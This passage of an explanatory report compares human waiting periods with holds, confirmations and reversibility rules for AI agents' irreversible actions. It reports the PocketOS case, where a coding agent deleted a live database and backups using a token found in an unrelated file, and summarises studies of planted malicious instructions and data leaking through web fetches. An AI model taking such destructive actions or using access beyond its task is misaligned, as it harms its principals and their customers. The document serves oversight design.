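Against this, Compassion & Choices' *Advocacy Group Praises New Bill* quotes a doctor who said that each of more than 80 patients had been thinking about assisted dying for weeks or months before the first visit. The account may be biased, because the doctor supports the law and patients have a reason to present their decision as settled. If it is right, most patients start considering the decision long before the legal wait begins.

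As with sterilization, a wait does little against pressure from relatives who live with the patient. In Oregon, 40% of those who died under the law in 2025 were concerned about being a burden on family, friends or caregivers, and another two weeks of illness would hardly ease that concern. Oregon Right to Life points out that doctors referred only two patients for psychological or psychiatric evaluation that year. This is a stronger criticism than the growing number of exemptions from the wait, since an evaluation, unlike a wait, can check for depression.

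Oregon's patients can also change their minds after receiving a prescription. Of the 5,520 people prescribed the medication since the law began, only 3,691 (67%) are known to have taken it. *Assisted dying*, by an English physician, treats this freedom as a reason for caution, because a patient can keep the drugs at home and take them without seeing the doctor again. In Canada, a patient who receives an injection has no such time to reconsider, so the case for a wait beforehand is stronger there.

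The right length of the wait also depends on how much life a patient would lose if the request were a mistake. A patient with ten days to live who acts on passing despair would lose at most ten days, while someone who might live for decades could lose far more. This supports both Oregon's exemption and Canada's 90 days, provided that doctors can tell the two kinds of patient apart. Sometimes they can't. Of the 400 people who died under Oregon's law in 2025, 24 had lived more than six months after receiving their prescription, even though qualifying for it required a prognosis of less than six months.

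### Fewer divorces or later ones?

South Korea and China make couples who agree to divorce wait before the divorce becomes final. Counting divorces just after such a law begins would exaggerate how many it prevents, because some couples would still be waiting for their divorce to become final.

Suppose 1,000 couples a month apply for divorce, and a new law makes each of them wait a month. Even if nobody has second thoughts, only 11,000 couples will divorce in the first year instead of 12,000. The total will return to 12,000 in the second year. But if one couple in twenty decides to stay married, the total will be 11,400 in the second year and every year after that. To tell the two effects apart, researchers need to follow the couples who withdraw and see whether they apply again.

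A waiting period meant to prevent hasty divorces may give the most power to the spouse the other is trying to escape. In China, either spouse can withdraw a joint application during the 30-day wait. A violent husband who agreed to divorce can therefore change his mind, or frighten his wife into changing hers. She can still sue for divorce, but she has lost the simpler route. A withdrawn application therefore doesn't always mean that the couple has reconciled.

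### Exceptions for emergencies

Lawmakers can exempt people whom a wait would hurt most, but they have to choose who decides and what counts as proof.

| Wait or cooling-off right | Who is exempt | Who decides | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted dying in Oregon | Patients expected to live less than 15 days | Doctor | Medical prognosis |
| Two-trip abortion rule in Texas, as it stood in 2018 | Women living more than 100 miles from a clinic | Set by law | Distance |
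| Divorce in South Korea | Spouses in urgent need, such as victims of violence | Court | Evidence of the danger |
| Right to cancel a US loan secured on a home | Borrowers with a personal financial emergency | Borrower | Signed statement describing it |

An exemption based on distance is easy to apply and hard to abuse, but it misses some people who need it. A woman without a car who lived 90 miles from a Texas clinic still had to make both trips. Myers estimates that less than 10% of Texans lived in counties that qualified.

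A doctor's prognosis fits the individual patient better but leaves more room for error. In 2025, Oregon's doctors exempted 193 patients from the waiting period, 30% of those who received prescriptions, up from 29% the year before. An exemption used this often may look like a loophole, since it is meant for people with days to live.

The Kaiser figures suggest it could be right. Of 100 patients who asked for the medication in California, 21 died within 15 days and 12 died later in the process. Suppose 50 of the remaining 67 received a prescription. If an exemption had allowed the 21 to receive one too, they would have made up about 30% of the patients with prescriptions. This doesn't show that Oregon's doctors apply the rule correctly, because the California and Oregon patients may differ. A better test would be to count how many exempted patients who never took the medication lived longer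 than 15 days.

A borrower who needs money at once, for example to repair a house after a storm, can waive the three-day right to cancel a loan so that the lender can pay immediately. The exception relies on the borrower's own account of the emergency, which federal rules require in a dated, signed statement. The rules also forbid printed waiver forms, which makes it harder for lenders to get waivers signed routinely, as some used-car dealers in Victoria did with their buyers.

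A borrower who lies about an emergency to skip the wait mostly gives up her own protection, so relying on her word is safer than relying on a gun buyer's. A court can check a spouse's claim of violence, but getting its decision may take as long as the wait. The same is true of exemptions for threatened gun buyers.

Exceptions can also require steps that people in an emergency have not taken. For instance, the 72-hour exception for sterilization helps only patients who have already signed the form.

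### What makes a short wait harmful?

A wait is more dangerous when the option may disappear before the wait ends. The Kaiser figures imply that about 1.6% of the remaining applicants died on each day of California's 15-day wait, or 21 in every 100 by the end. If a mistaken death is five times as bad as losing the choice of assisted dying, the wait would have to prevent more than four mistaken deaths per 100 applicants to be worthwhile. For someone who thinks a mistaken death is a hundred times as bad, preventing about one per 500 would be enough. Much of the dispute over the 15 days is about this comparison and about how often patients reconsider, which cannot be inferred from the deaths during the wait.

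Most of the harm from requiring a second trip doesn't depend on how long the wait is. If a 72-hour wait is cut to 24 hours, a woman must still find childcare, take time off work and travel twice. Letting her receive the information by telephone would remove the extra trip while keeping the 72-hour wait. Myers's results suggest that this would help her more than a shorter wait.

Another month of marriage may be a nuisance for most couples, but it may bring serious injury to a few if the danger continues during the wait. A safe place to stay can reduce the danger without ending the wait, as long as the spouse at risk can reach it and the other spouse can't cancel the divorce application.

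A waiting period burdens people who are already certain and does little to help them. They are hard to exempt, because anyone in a hurry can claim to be certain, and some women in the Utah study who seemed sure still developed doubts. But a law could count the time people have already spent deciding. For example, the waiting period could begin with a patient's first phone call and run while she waits for an appointment she needs anyway.

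## How are irreversible actions by AI agents held or undone today?

A gun buyer or a patient knows what she has asked for, so she can use a waiting period to reconsider. The principal of an AI agent, the person or organisation it acts for, may learn of an action only after it has happened. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted a company's live database in nine seconds without being asked to delete anything.

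### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, according to NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026). While doing routine work on a test copy of the system, the agent found a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

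To do so, the agent needed an access token, a code that shows Railway a request is authorised. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task, according to Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, and Crane says he did not know it could also delete data. The volume held the live database and its backups.

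When Crane asked why, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test copy. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model's explanation of its own mistake may be wrong. But Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side and agrees on the main facts. The agent found the token on the user's machine, and Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands, carried out the request at once.

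By Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Staff rebuilt the bookings from payment logs, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. On Sunday evening, Railway's chief executive recovered everything within an hour from internal emergency backups, as Ta Nea's *Αδιανόητο* (2026) reports. Railway keeps these backups for events such as natural disasters or hardware failures, and customers can't restore them themselves.

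In July 2026, another developer's agent, running Claude Opus 5, mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

### Ways to stop or undo an action

Software companies use four main devices against such mistakes. They have different defaults if nobody responds.

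| Device | When a person can step in | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Before the action, while the agent waits | The action doesn't happen |
| Approval queue | Before the action, which waits with others | The action doesn't happen |
| Timed hold | Until the time runs out | The action goes ahead |
| Restoration from a saved state | Afterwards, as long as a good copy survives | The damage stands |

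**Confirmation** is the simplest safeguard. The agent proposes an action, and the software pauses until a person approves or rejects it. Crane complained that Railway never asked anyone to type "DELETE" before it wiped the volume. But an agent can type "DELETE" too, so the request has to reach a person through a channel that the agent doesn't control.

**An approval queue** collects proposed changes so that a person can review them together. On Railway, a user can add a service, change a setting and remove a database, but none of these changes takes effect until she reviews a list of them and approves it. She can also discard one change and keep the rest. A queue suits work that can wait, but it is little use to an agent that needs the result of one change before it can plan the next.

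**A timed hold** lets the action go ahead unless someone cancels it. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes the steps after someone deletes a volume from Railway's website:

1. Railway checks that the user is an administrator and asks for a second proof of identity if she has set one up.
2. It records a deletion time 48 hours ahead.
3. It emails the administrators.
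4. It waits for someone to cancel.
5. If someone does, it restores the volume. Otherwise, it destroys the volume permanently when the 48 hours are up.

If the process fails partway through, Railway clears the deletion time and reports the error, so the data stays in place. But if a request doesn't identify the user or the set of changes it belongs to, the code that Abdelwahab published skips the wait and deletes the volume immediately. It would be safer to wait when this information is missing.

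The hold did not protect PocketOS because Railway applied it only to deletions made on its website, and the agent used the API. Railway already knew about this gap. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a forum thread about a volume that disappeared on 13 April, a Railway employee explained that API deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway closed the gap within a week of the PocketOS deletion, and its *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) describes the new 48-hour hold.

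Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so a 48-hour hold would almost certainly have saved his data. But a company that closes for a long weekend might not read the warning email in time.

The hold also covers only commands that Railway itself handles. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway's support forum for help after a command inside a database destroyed a business's bookings and financial records. A reply explained that Railway's safeguards applied to deleting a whole volume, but not to running a destructive command inside one. An agent with access to the database could run the same command.

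**Restoration from a saved state** can undo an action after it has happened. Railway's documentation describes daily backups, kept for six days, and weekly and monthly backups, kept for longer. To restore a backup, Railway replaces the current volume with a new one containing the saved data. The customer loses any changes made since the backup, which can be a whole day's work even with daily backups. Deleting a volume also deletes its backups, although Railway now delays that deletion too.

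### How Magentic-UI decides when to ask

An agent that asked for confirmation before every click would be exhausting to use. Magentic-UI, an experimental agent from Microsoft Research, asks only about some actions. To determine which ones, its developers label each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025).

Suppose an employee asks the agent to book her a shuttle to work for the next day. She reads its plan and accepts or edits it. The agent scrolls through the timetable, and the guard lets it continue because scrolling is never irreversible. To book a seat, the agent has to click a button. Clicks carry the label "maybe" because a click can open a menu or spend money.

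The guard therefore sends the proposed click to a second language model, which classifies it as needing approval or not. The software shows the employee any click classified as needing approval and waits for her to approve or reject it. A file upload would go to her for approval without this check, because uploads are always irreversible.

This spares her most of the prompts, but the second model can make mistakes too. If it takes the final "Confirm" button for an ordinary menu button, the agent books the shuttle without asking her. Mozannar and colleagues had the software approve every action automatically when they measured how well the agent completed tasks alone, so those scores don't measure how many mistakes the guard catches.

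The "always" and "never" labels are also crude, because they apply to every action of a given type, whatever its details. Uploading a file to a private folder is easy to reverse, but uploading it to a public website may not be.

### Five levels of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint dated 17 November, propose a finer scale that takes these details into account.

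| Level | What recovery would take | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act |
| R1 | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A known further step, at a limited cost, that leads to an acceptable result | Ask, or spend from a budget agreed in advance |
| R3 | Help from a person or an outside process, or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
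| R4 | Nobody can recall the action or make up for it | Never act alone |

An action counts as R1 only if someone saved the earlier state in full, the principal can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or used the changed version. A public message is R4 even if the agent can delete it a minute later, because anyone who has already read it still knows what it said.

Waghmare and Sufi used an AI system to help apply the scale to 536 tools that agents can use. They labelled 62% R0 and 21% R4. The label can change with the request, so a database tool can get a lower level for a simple query than for a command that changes records. The software normally treats a tool it doesn't recognise as R4.

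These labels are drafts, and many are doubtful. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools, his ratings matched the draft labels for only 75. He rated 67 higher and six lower. Some of the disagreement arose because the definitions were unclear about, for example, whether an action counts as disclosure if it incidentally notifies someone.

Many tools come with simple hints from their developers, such as whether the tool only reads data or can destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi compared these hints with their own labels for 481 tools. For 61 of them, switching from the hints to the labels would change whether a person had to approve the action. The comparison doesn't show whether the hints or the labels are right.

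They then tested the scale on records of 2,158 earlier runs of an agent working through benchmark tasks. In 949 of the runs, someone had planted malicious instructions in the material that the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of those to a particular action. For each rule, they counted how often the software would have stopped to ask a person.

| Rule | Harmful actions stopped, out of 29 | Requests for approval in 1,209 harmless runs |
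|---|---|---|
| Ask only about the most severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about actions that write or change something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility levels, plus a check on data leaving | 29 | 1,904 |

The last rule stopped 11 more harmful actions than the second, with only nine more requests. The improvement comes from the check on outgoing data. Once the agent has read any data, the software treats every action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. Fetching a web page can send data out, because an attacker can get the agent to put a secret in the address it requests.

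All 11 extra cases depend on not counting a web page fetch as ordinary reading. When Waghmare and Sufi did count it that way, the rule stopped 18 actions, the same as the simpler rule. This is good evidence that an action that looks like reading can do permanent harm, but it is little evidence on whether five levels work better than two.

The 29 out of 29 is also not a success rate against attacks, because it leaves out the 18 successful attacks that Waghmare and Sufi could not link to a single action. All the runs come from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The figure also counts an action as stopped if the software would have asked a person about it, even though that person might have approved it.

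### When restoring the old state does more damage

Restoring an earlier state exactly can destroy work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, had someone else edit a different paragraph, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit.

Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the other person's work every time. A method that restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since left both edits in place. A merge, which compares the versions to reverse only the agent's part, removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's, unless both edits were on the same line. In that case, it left the file unchanged.

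The same thing happened in a database. The agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database to exactly its earlier state, but the row was lost. Comparing the database before and after would have shown a perfect recovery.

PocketOS faced a version of this problem because its customers spent the weekend rebuilding bookings by hand and presumably made new ones. Restoring Friday's data on Sunday therefore could not by itself bring the records up to date. A mistake that goes unnoticed for longer leaves more later work to preserve.

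Even a small action can be reversible on one computer and not on another. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a simple web form and closed the tab without saving. When they reopened the tab, Chromium and Firefox restored the text, but Safari didn't. None of the three browsers restored text typed into a richer editor, the kind many websites use for formatted text. A rule that labels "close tab" as reversible would therefore be wrong for some users.

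### Choosing between acting, checking and asking

Reversibility alone can't tell an agent when to ask, because the chance of a mistake and the harm it would do also matter. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, published in October, combine all three. Before each action, their software estimates p, the probability that the action is wrong, and c, the harm it would then do on a scale from 0 to 1. It chooses whichever option m has the lowest total cost:

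γpc + λk + μq.

Here γ is the share of mistakes that the option lets through, k is the computing it uses, and q is the trouble it causes a person. The weights λ and μ set how much k and q count. The available options depend on how reversible the action is. The software can test a reversible change in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, but not an irreversible payment. It asks for approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. It can also ask the person what she meant if the instruction is unclear.

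The table applies the formula to three actions that each have a 20% chance of being wrong. The weights are the standard ones from the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, and the harm values are illustrative.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Just act | Check automatically | Try in a sandbox | Ask for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 0.05 | **0.01** | 0.02 | – | – |
| Edit a file | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.05 | **0.04** | – |
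| Transfer money | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.10 | – | **0.06** |

A system that looked only at the chance of error would treat all three actions alike.

Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation 20 times, each with 120,000 actions divided into tasks of 20. They gave every rule except the first in the table below the same computing budget.

| Rule | Tasks with a serious error | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
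| Never check | 32.8% | 0% |
| Check actions most likely to be wrong | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Check actions that would do most harm | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| Check actions with the highest p × c | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 8.7% |

CASEL made fewer serious errors than a rule based only on the chance of a mistake. It made slightly more than the two simpler rules that took harm into account, but it requested human approval less often than they did. Multiplying the chance of a mistake by its harm seems to provide most of the benefit, and the rest of the formula mainly reduces the number of approval requests.

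Zhang and colleagues also tried a refinement that gave each task a fixed risk budget and made the software stricter once the agent had used it up. Serious errors rose to 11.8% of tasks, because the software focused on minor actions late in the task.

These results come from a simulation in which Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each option works. They assumed that human approval removes 96% of mistakes. If a reviewer caught only half, asking about the money transfer would carry a penalty of 0.14, and an automatic check would be the better choice. With these weights, asking is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than about three-quarters of the mistakes.

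### Can reviewers keep up?

A busy reviewer probably would not catch that many. In the harmless runs that Waghmare and Sufi studied, their rule triggered an average of 1.57 approval requests per task. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had completed its task, only 119 would have finished without a request.

Someone who supervises 100 such tasks a day gets about 157 requests. If each takes 20 seconds to read, she spends 52 minutes a day reading them. If one task in a thousand contains an attack, she will approve nearly 1,600 harmless requests for every attack she meets. If she starts approving everything without reading it, she will almost always be right, so her daily experience will give her no reason to start reading again.

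Sufi's own review of the tool labels shows how easily this can happen. He rated the first nine tools interactively, with explanations. For the other 139, he approved an AI system's proposed ratings in batches. At least one proposal wrongly rated a browser tool as having no effect, although the tool can write its results to a file. Sufi knew the scale well and wasn't guarding a live system, so an ordinary user who wants to get on with her work is unlikely to be more careful. But one reviewer's habits can't show how often people approve harmful actions.

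Mozannar and colleagues cite many studies in which people working with an AI system did worse than the person or the system alone, because they relied on it too much or too little. They also want one person to run several agents at once, and they see people's ability to oversee all the agents as the main limit. Their software marks the tasks that are waiting for the user, which makes requests easier to find but doesn't give the user more time to judge them.

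A timed hold avoids interrupting the user, but she still has to review the action. If she ignores a request for approval, the task stalls and she will probably notice, whereas if she ignores a warning of a pending deletion, the data is deleted when the hold ends.

### Holds in banking, blockchains and software

Other automated systems already delay actions that are hard to reverse. British banks must normally complete a payment by the end of the next business day. Under the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, they can take until the end of the fourth business day if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to contact the customer or someone else. Most payments are not delayed, so the rule burdens far fewer people than a universal waiting period would.

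This works only if the bank can pick out suspicious payments and the call changes the customer's mind. A fraudster may have told her to expect the call and to lie about what the payment is for. Some customers will insist on paying or send the money another way.

Many blockchain services use a time lock, which delays approved changes to their code. Users can inspect a change before it takes effect and withdraw their money if they don't like it, but the time lock also delays repairs.

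In 2021, a faulty update to Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, let some users claim far too many of its tokens, putting tens of millions of dollars' worth at risk. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that nobody could switch the payments off because every change had to go through a seven-day process. The time lock took only two of those days, and review and voting took the rest. A service can avoid this problem by letting someone pause payments immediately while keeping the delay for everything else, but users then have to trust whoever holds that power.

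Software developers have started to wait before installing new versions of the components they rely on. In September 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several popular JavaScript components, and the maintainers and the registry removed those versions within hours. A developer whose tools blocked any release less than a day old would have avoided them. That month, pnpm, a program that installs such components, added a setting for a minimum release age.

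This wait works because other people and automatic scanners examine the new version in the meantime, without the developer having to reconsider anything. It would work less well if everyone waited without examining the version. The wait also delays urgent security fixes, so pnpm lets developers exempt particular components.

### Cancelling what an agent buys

If an agent makes a bad purchase, its principal may still be able to cancel. The European right to withdraw from online purchases depends on how the trader and the consumer made the contract, not on who placed the order, so it should cover a coat that an agent ordered. Since June 2026, traders in the European Union have had to provide a withdrawal function on the websites where they sell. An agent could presumably use this function too, which would help people who find cancelling a nuisance.

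The exceptions are more of a problem, because the principal can't withdraw if her agent books a hotel for the wrong weekend or gives a tailor the wrong measurements. She gives up the right to withdraw from a film download only by her own express consent, and it is unclear whether her agent can give that consent by ticking a box.

American law has a rule about mistakes in automated sales, but it fits AI agents badly. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Section 10 covers a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's "electronic agent", such as a shop's automatic ordering system. Suppose a shopper types 10 instead of 1, and the website gives her no chance to correct it. She can cancel the order if she tells the shop promptly, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the goods and hasn't benefited from them.

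If her own AI agent orders ten by mistake, Section 10 probably doesn't help her, because it protects against an error "made by the individual" and she made none. She would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake or the shop's returns policy. Under Section 14 of the same law, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed it, so she can't get out of the contract simply by saying she never saw the order.

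The rule also stops applying if the shop gave her a chance to catch the error, such as a page that shows the order before she confirms it. An agent that misunderstood its instructions is likely to click straight through that page, and the shop can then argue that it offered the chance to correct the mistake.

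## What does the record imply for holding periods on AI agents?

A principal who can't cancel what her agent has ordered may prefer to stop the order before it goes out. A holding period would give her time to do that, because the software would delay the agent's action for a set time. Delegation Risk Framework's *Temporal Patterns*, a set of designs for controlling AI systems, suggests 24 hours for deleting data, four hours for large transactions, an hour for publishing content and 15 minutes for minor updates, but offers no evidence for these lengths.

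Nobody appears to have published a trial of holding periods on AI agents. Waghmare and Sufi replayed old records and left live trials to future work, and Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation. The case for a hold therefore rests on reasoning about how agents work, a few incidents, and the record of delays for people, much of which doesn't carry over to agents.

### Which purposes of delay carry over?

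Lawmakers often make people wait because a passing mood may be behind their choice. There is no evidence that an AI agent has a similar state that passes with time. During a hold, the language model behind the agent does nothing unless the software runs it again, and even then, the same model with the same inputs will tend to repeat its mistake.

A model that is run again on the same input won't always propose the same action, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose that a model has wrongly proposed a deletion and would propose it again in 60% of further runs. A second run would catch 40% of such mistakes, which is a reason to do one. But the software can do it within seconds, so the benefit of a second run doesn't justify a 48-hour hold.

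*Governing AI Agents* (2025) makes a related argument that penalties may not work on agents, because agents don't necessarily share people's interests or motivations. Abdelwahab writes, without giving figures, that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may do more damage trying to fix the first error. If he is right, holding one action is not enough when the agent can carry on with others based on the same mistake.

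Delay can also free people from pressure. For an agent, the closest equivalent to a pushy salesman is a malicious instruction planted in an email or a web page. That text is still in the agent's records when the hold ends. *Temporal Patterns* recommends delay as a defence against false urgency. Delay may help a person who reads the request, but it won't help the agent unless someone removes the text.

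The benefit of waiting for information carries over to AI agents, as long as somebody uses the information. The best evidence comes from programs that update software components automatically. The malicious JavaScript components of September 2025 were available for about two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. GitHub's update program, Dependabot, now waits at least three days before it proposes a routine update, so that other people can find malicious releases first. This evidence applies directly to agents that install software and by analogy to other agents.

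Some holds produce the information themselves. Deleting an encryption key makes all the data locked with it permanently unreadable, so AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, makes customers wait 7 to 30 days. The key stops working as soon as the wait begins, rather than on the last day, and the customer can set an alarm for any attempt to use it. If the payroll system needs the key, the customer finds out while she can still cancel the deletion.

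Some keys come in pairs, and the alarm does not detect use of the public half outside AWS. Anyone who has that half can keep encrypting data with it during the wait, and nobody can decrypt that data after the deletion.

A hold also gives a reviewer time to spot an error, or an affected person time to object. For example, a supplier who hears that a customer will start paying into a new bank account can reply that she never changed banks. This works only if someone receives the message and has the power to stop the action.

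### When the principal needs the time

Suppose a freelancer is furious about an unpaid invoice and tells her agent to email all the client's customers about it. The agent understands her correctly and sends 300 emails within a minute. A reviewer looking for the agent's mistakes would find none, because the impulse was the freelancer's own. Without an agent, she might have spent an afternoon collecting addresses and cooled down before she finished.

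The evidence about people applies most directly here. It suggests that the software should show her the email and the list of recipients at once and then wait, because in the experiments by Imas and colleagues, waiting changed people's choices only if they knew the terms when the wait began. The software should also ask her again at the end, since only people who were asked switched in the Deakin experiment. The effect may still be modest, because in the negotiation experiment few people who had a day to revise an answer did so.

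An immediate request for confirmation would not help a furious principal, because she would still be furious and would click "yes". When an agent has misread a calm instruction, the principal only needs to hear what it is about to do, so an immediate question is better than a day's hold. Software could separate the two cases by checking whether the principal asked for the action or the agent inferred it. The PocketOS agent inferred the deletion, so a question to Crane would probably have been enough.

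An agent that holds people's own instructions also restricts them for their own good, even though many drastic instructions are well considered. A principal could choose in advance what to hold, such as messages she writes after midnight. But if people underestimate how much their moods will change, they will also underestimate how much they need the hold. One answer is to turn the hold on by default and let anyone turn it off, with the change taking effect the next day.

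### How much can one reviewer catch?

The numbers in this example are invented. A company's agents propose 200 actions a day that the software holds for 24 hours, and two of them are mistakes. One reviewer has time to check 50, and she recognises 80% of the mistakes she sees.

If she picks the 50 actions at random, she sees a quarter of the mistakes, or 0.5 a day, and stops 0.4 a day. If the software ranks the actions so that the 50 she checks include 90% of the mistakes, she sees 1.8 a day and stops 1.44. This ranking more than triples the number of mistakes she stops for the same amount of work.

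A longer hold alone doesn't help while she can check only 50 actions a day. With a week's hold she has more actions to choose from each morning, but 200 new ones still arrive every day and 150 go through unchecked. Extra time helps if it covers a weekend when she is away, evens out busy and quiet days, or allows time for new information that improves the ranking, such as a customer's complaint.

The company could instead make every action wait until she has checked it. The queue would then grow by 150 actions a day. After 30 days, 4,500 would be waiting, and a new one would wait 90 days. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes the general point that capping a reviewer's workload gives her time to review each case properly but doesn't limit the backlog. It gives the expected wait as the backlog divided by the number of cases she clears per day.

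With a fixed hold, the company has to decide what to do with the 150 unchecked actions. If the reviewer chooses which actions to check at random, the unchecked ones contain 1.5 mistakes and 148.5 sound actions on average. The table assumes that the reviewer never rejects a sound action.

| Checking | Unchecked actions | Mistakes that take effect each day | Sound actions lost each day |
|---|---|---|---|
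| Random | Go ahead | 1.6 | 0 |
| Random | Lapse | 0.1 | 148.5 |
| Ranked | Go ahead | 0.56 | 0 |
| Ranked | Lapse | 0.36 | 149.8 |

Under random checking, letting the unchecked actions lapse is better only if a mistake does more than 99 times as much harm as losing a sound action. With good ranking, the threshold rises to 749 times because fewer mistakes remain among the unchecked actions.

The last row also shows that ranking can let more mistakes through. If unchecked actions lapse, a mistake can take effect only when the reviewer checks the action and misses the mistake, so showing her more mistakes gives her more chances to miss one. In that case she should spend her time on the actions the company most needs to go ahead.

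All of this assumes that the reviewer recognises 80% of mistakes however many actions she checks. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and finds that asking her about more actions can make an agent less safe. This result comes from a model, not a study of people at work. Suppose the reviewer in the example hurries through 100 actions a day and recognises only 35% of the mistakes she sees. Even if the ranking puts 95% of the mistakes in front of her, she stops only 0.67 a day, less than half as many as before.

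Some direct evidence supports checking selectively. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which sending selected cases to people caught about 15% more of the real problems than blanket oversight did, when both raised false alarms on 1% of harmless cases. The gain is useful but much smaller than the one in the example, where the ranking is very good.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that companies measure how many mistakes their reviewers catch by planting known errors among the requests. If a company plants five a day for 20 days and the reviewer catches 80 of the 100, her true catch rate is probably between about 71% and 87%. Under random checking, she would see only ten real mistakes in the same 20 days, and nobody would know which ones she had missed until the damage appeared.

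### Which actions should wait, and for how long?

A hold makes sense for an action that is hard to undo and can safely wait, if somebody is likely to learn something in the meantime. The support for sorting actions by reversibility comes from a simulation of agents by Zhang and colleagues. The share of tasks with a serious error was 7.0% when their software matched the safeguard to how reversible the action was, and 15.5% when it used only automatic checks. Firearm laws that exempt people who already own a gun are similarly meant to limit the wait to cases where it could matter.

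The rule should not depend on the agent's description of its actions. The PocketOS agent mistook a live database for a test copy, so it would presumably have rated the deletion as harmless. A second language model may make the same mistake. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide for developers, warns that planted text could cause a model to rate a dangerous action as low-risk. The guide advises using fixed rules to decide which actions need approval.

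An agent could also delete 10,000 records one at a time and never trigger a rule about large deletions. *Temporal Patterns* therefore proposes adding up the requester's recent actions and requiring a longer wait if their combined effect is large. Neither this rule nor the AWS advice comes with test results.

The length of a hold should depend mainly on how quickly people notice mistakes in that kind of action, because a hold that ends before anyone notices the mistake achieves nothing. *Temporal Patterns* instead sets longer holds for more serious actions, but the seriousness of a mistake doesn't determine how soon anyone will notice it.

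There is direct evidence on holding periods for software updates. In *package managers need to cool down* (2026), William Woodruff examined ten attacks that spread through software components and found that eight had a window of opportunity of less than a week. GitHub chose a three-day wait after a review of 21 incidents found that people often caught malicious releases within hours. These lists leave out attacks that nobody has found yet, so they make discovery look faster than it is. GitHub acknowledges that its wait does little against a backdoor that an attacker leaves dormant.

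Many projects wait longer than GitHub's three days. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 64.3% of the settings with a general delay used seven days. This doesn't show that a week is best, because many projects may not have worked out a length for themselves. Of 75 cases in which a project adopted the delay purely for security, 43 followed a warning from an automatic checking tool.

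How soon someone notices a deletion depends on how often people use the data. Rental companies noticed by the next morning that their PocketOS bookings were missing. If a key is used only for a monthly payroll run, a 7-day wait has about a 23% chance of including the run, while AWS's default 30-day wait almost certainly includes it. If a key is used once a year, a 30-day wait has only an 8% chance of including that use.

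### Who should know, and what should silence mean?

Someone with the power to stop the action has to know about it, and so should the people it would harm, if the company can reach them. The PocketOS case is direct evidence for this, since Crane was contacting Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. AWS says reviewers need to see the agent's reasoning, its sources and the likely consequences, because review becomes a formality if they see only the proposed action. If the first reviewer is away, the request should go to a second.

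Several designs for agents treat silence as a refusal. In *Right to History* (2026), a held action is rejected if nobody answers in time. AWS describes blocking as the typical fallback. *SARC* (2026) compares the expected wait for a reviewer with how long the action can still be reversed. If nobody can respond within that time, the system must refuse. For instance, if a payment can be recalled for 30 minutes and reviewers take two hours to answer, the system must block the payment.

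None of these designs is backed by evidence that refusal is the better default. The record of delays for people shows by analogy that the default can decide the outcome, as it did for many of the newspaper's trial subscribers, but it does not show which default to choose. Refusal is safer when the principal never asked for the irreversible action, but it can also block an action she wanted, just as women missed operations they wanted when their consent expired. The software should at least tell the principal that her request has lapsed, so that she can make it again.

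In *Right to History*, the software also reserves part of the agent's budget for each held action and keeps a fifth of that amount if a person rejects the action or the time runs out. This could discourage an agent from flooding its reviewer with requests, but only if the agent takes its budget into account.

### Who can waive a hold?

The agent must not be able to waive its own hold. For other waivers, the best guide is an analogy with the emergency exceptions to waiting periods for people, which can rely more safely on a borrower's word than on a gun buyer's. A principal should be able to waive a hold on deleting her own photographs, but not a hold that protects her customers' bookings.

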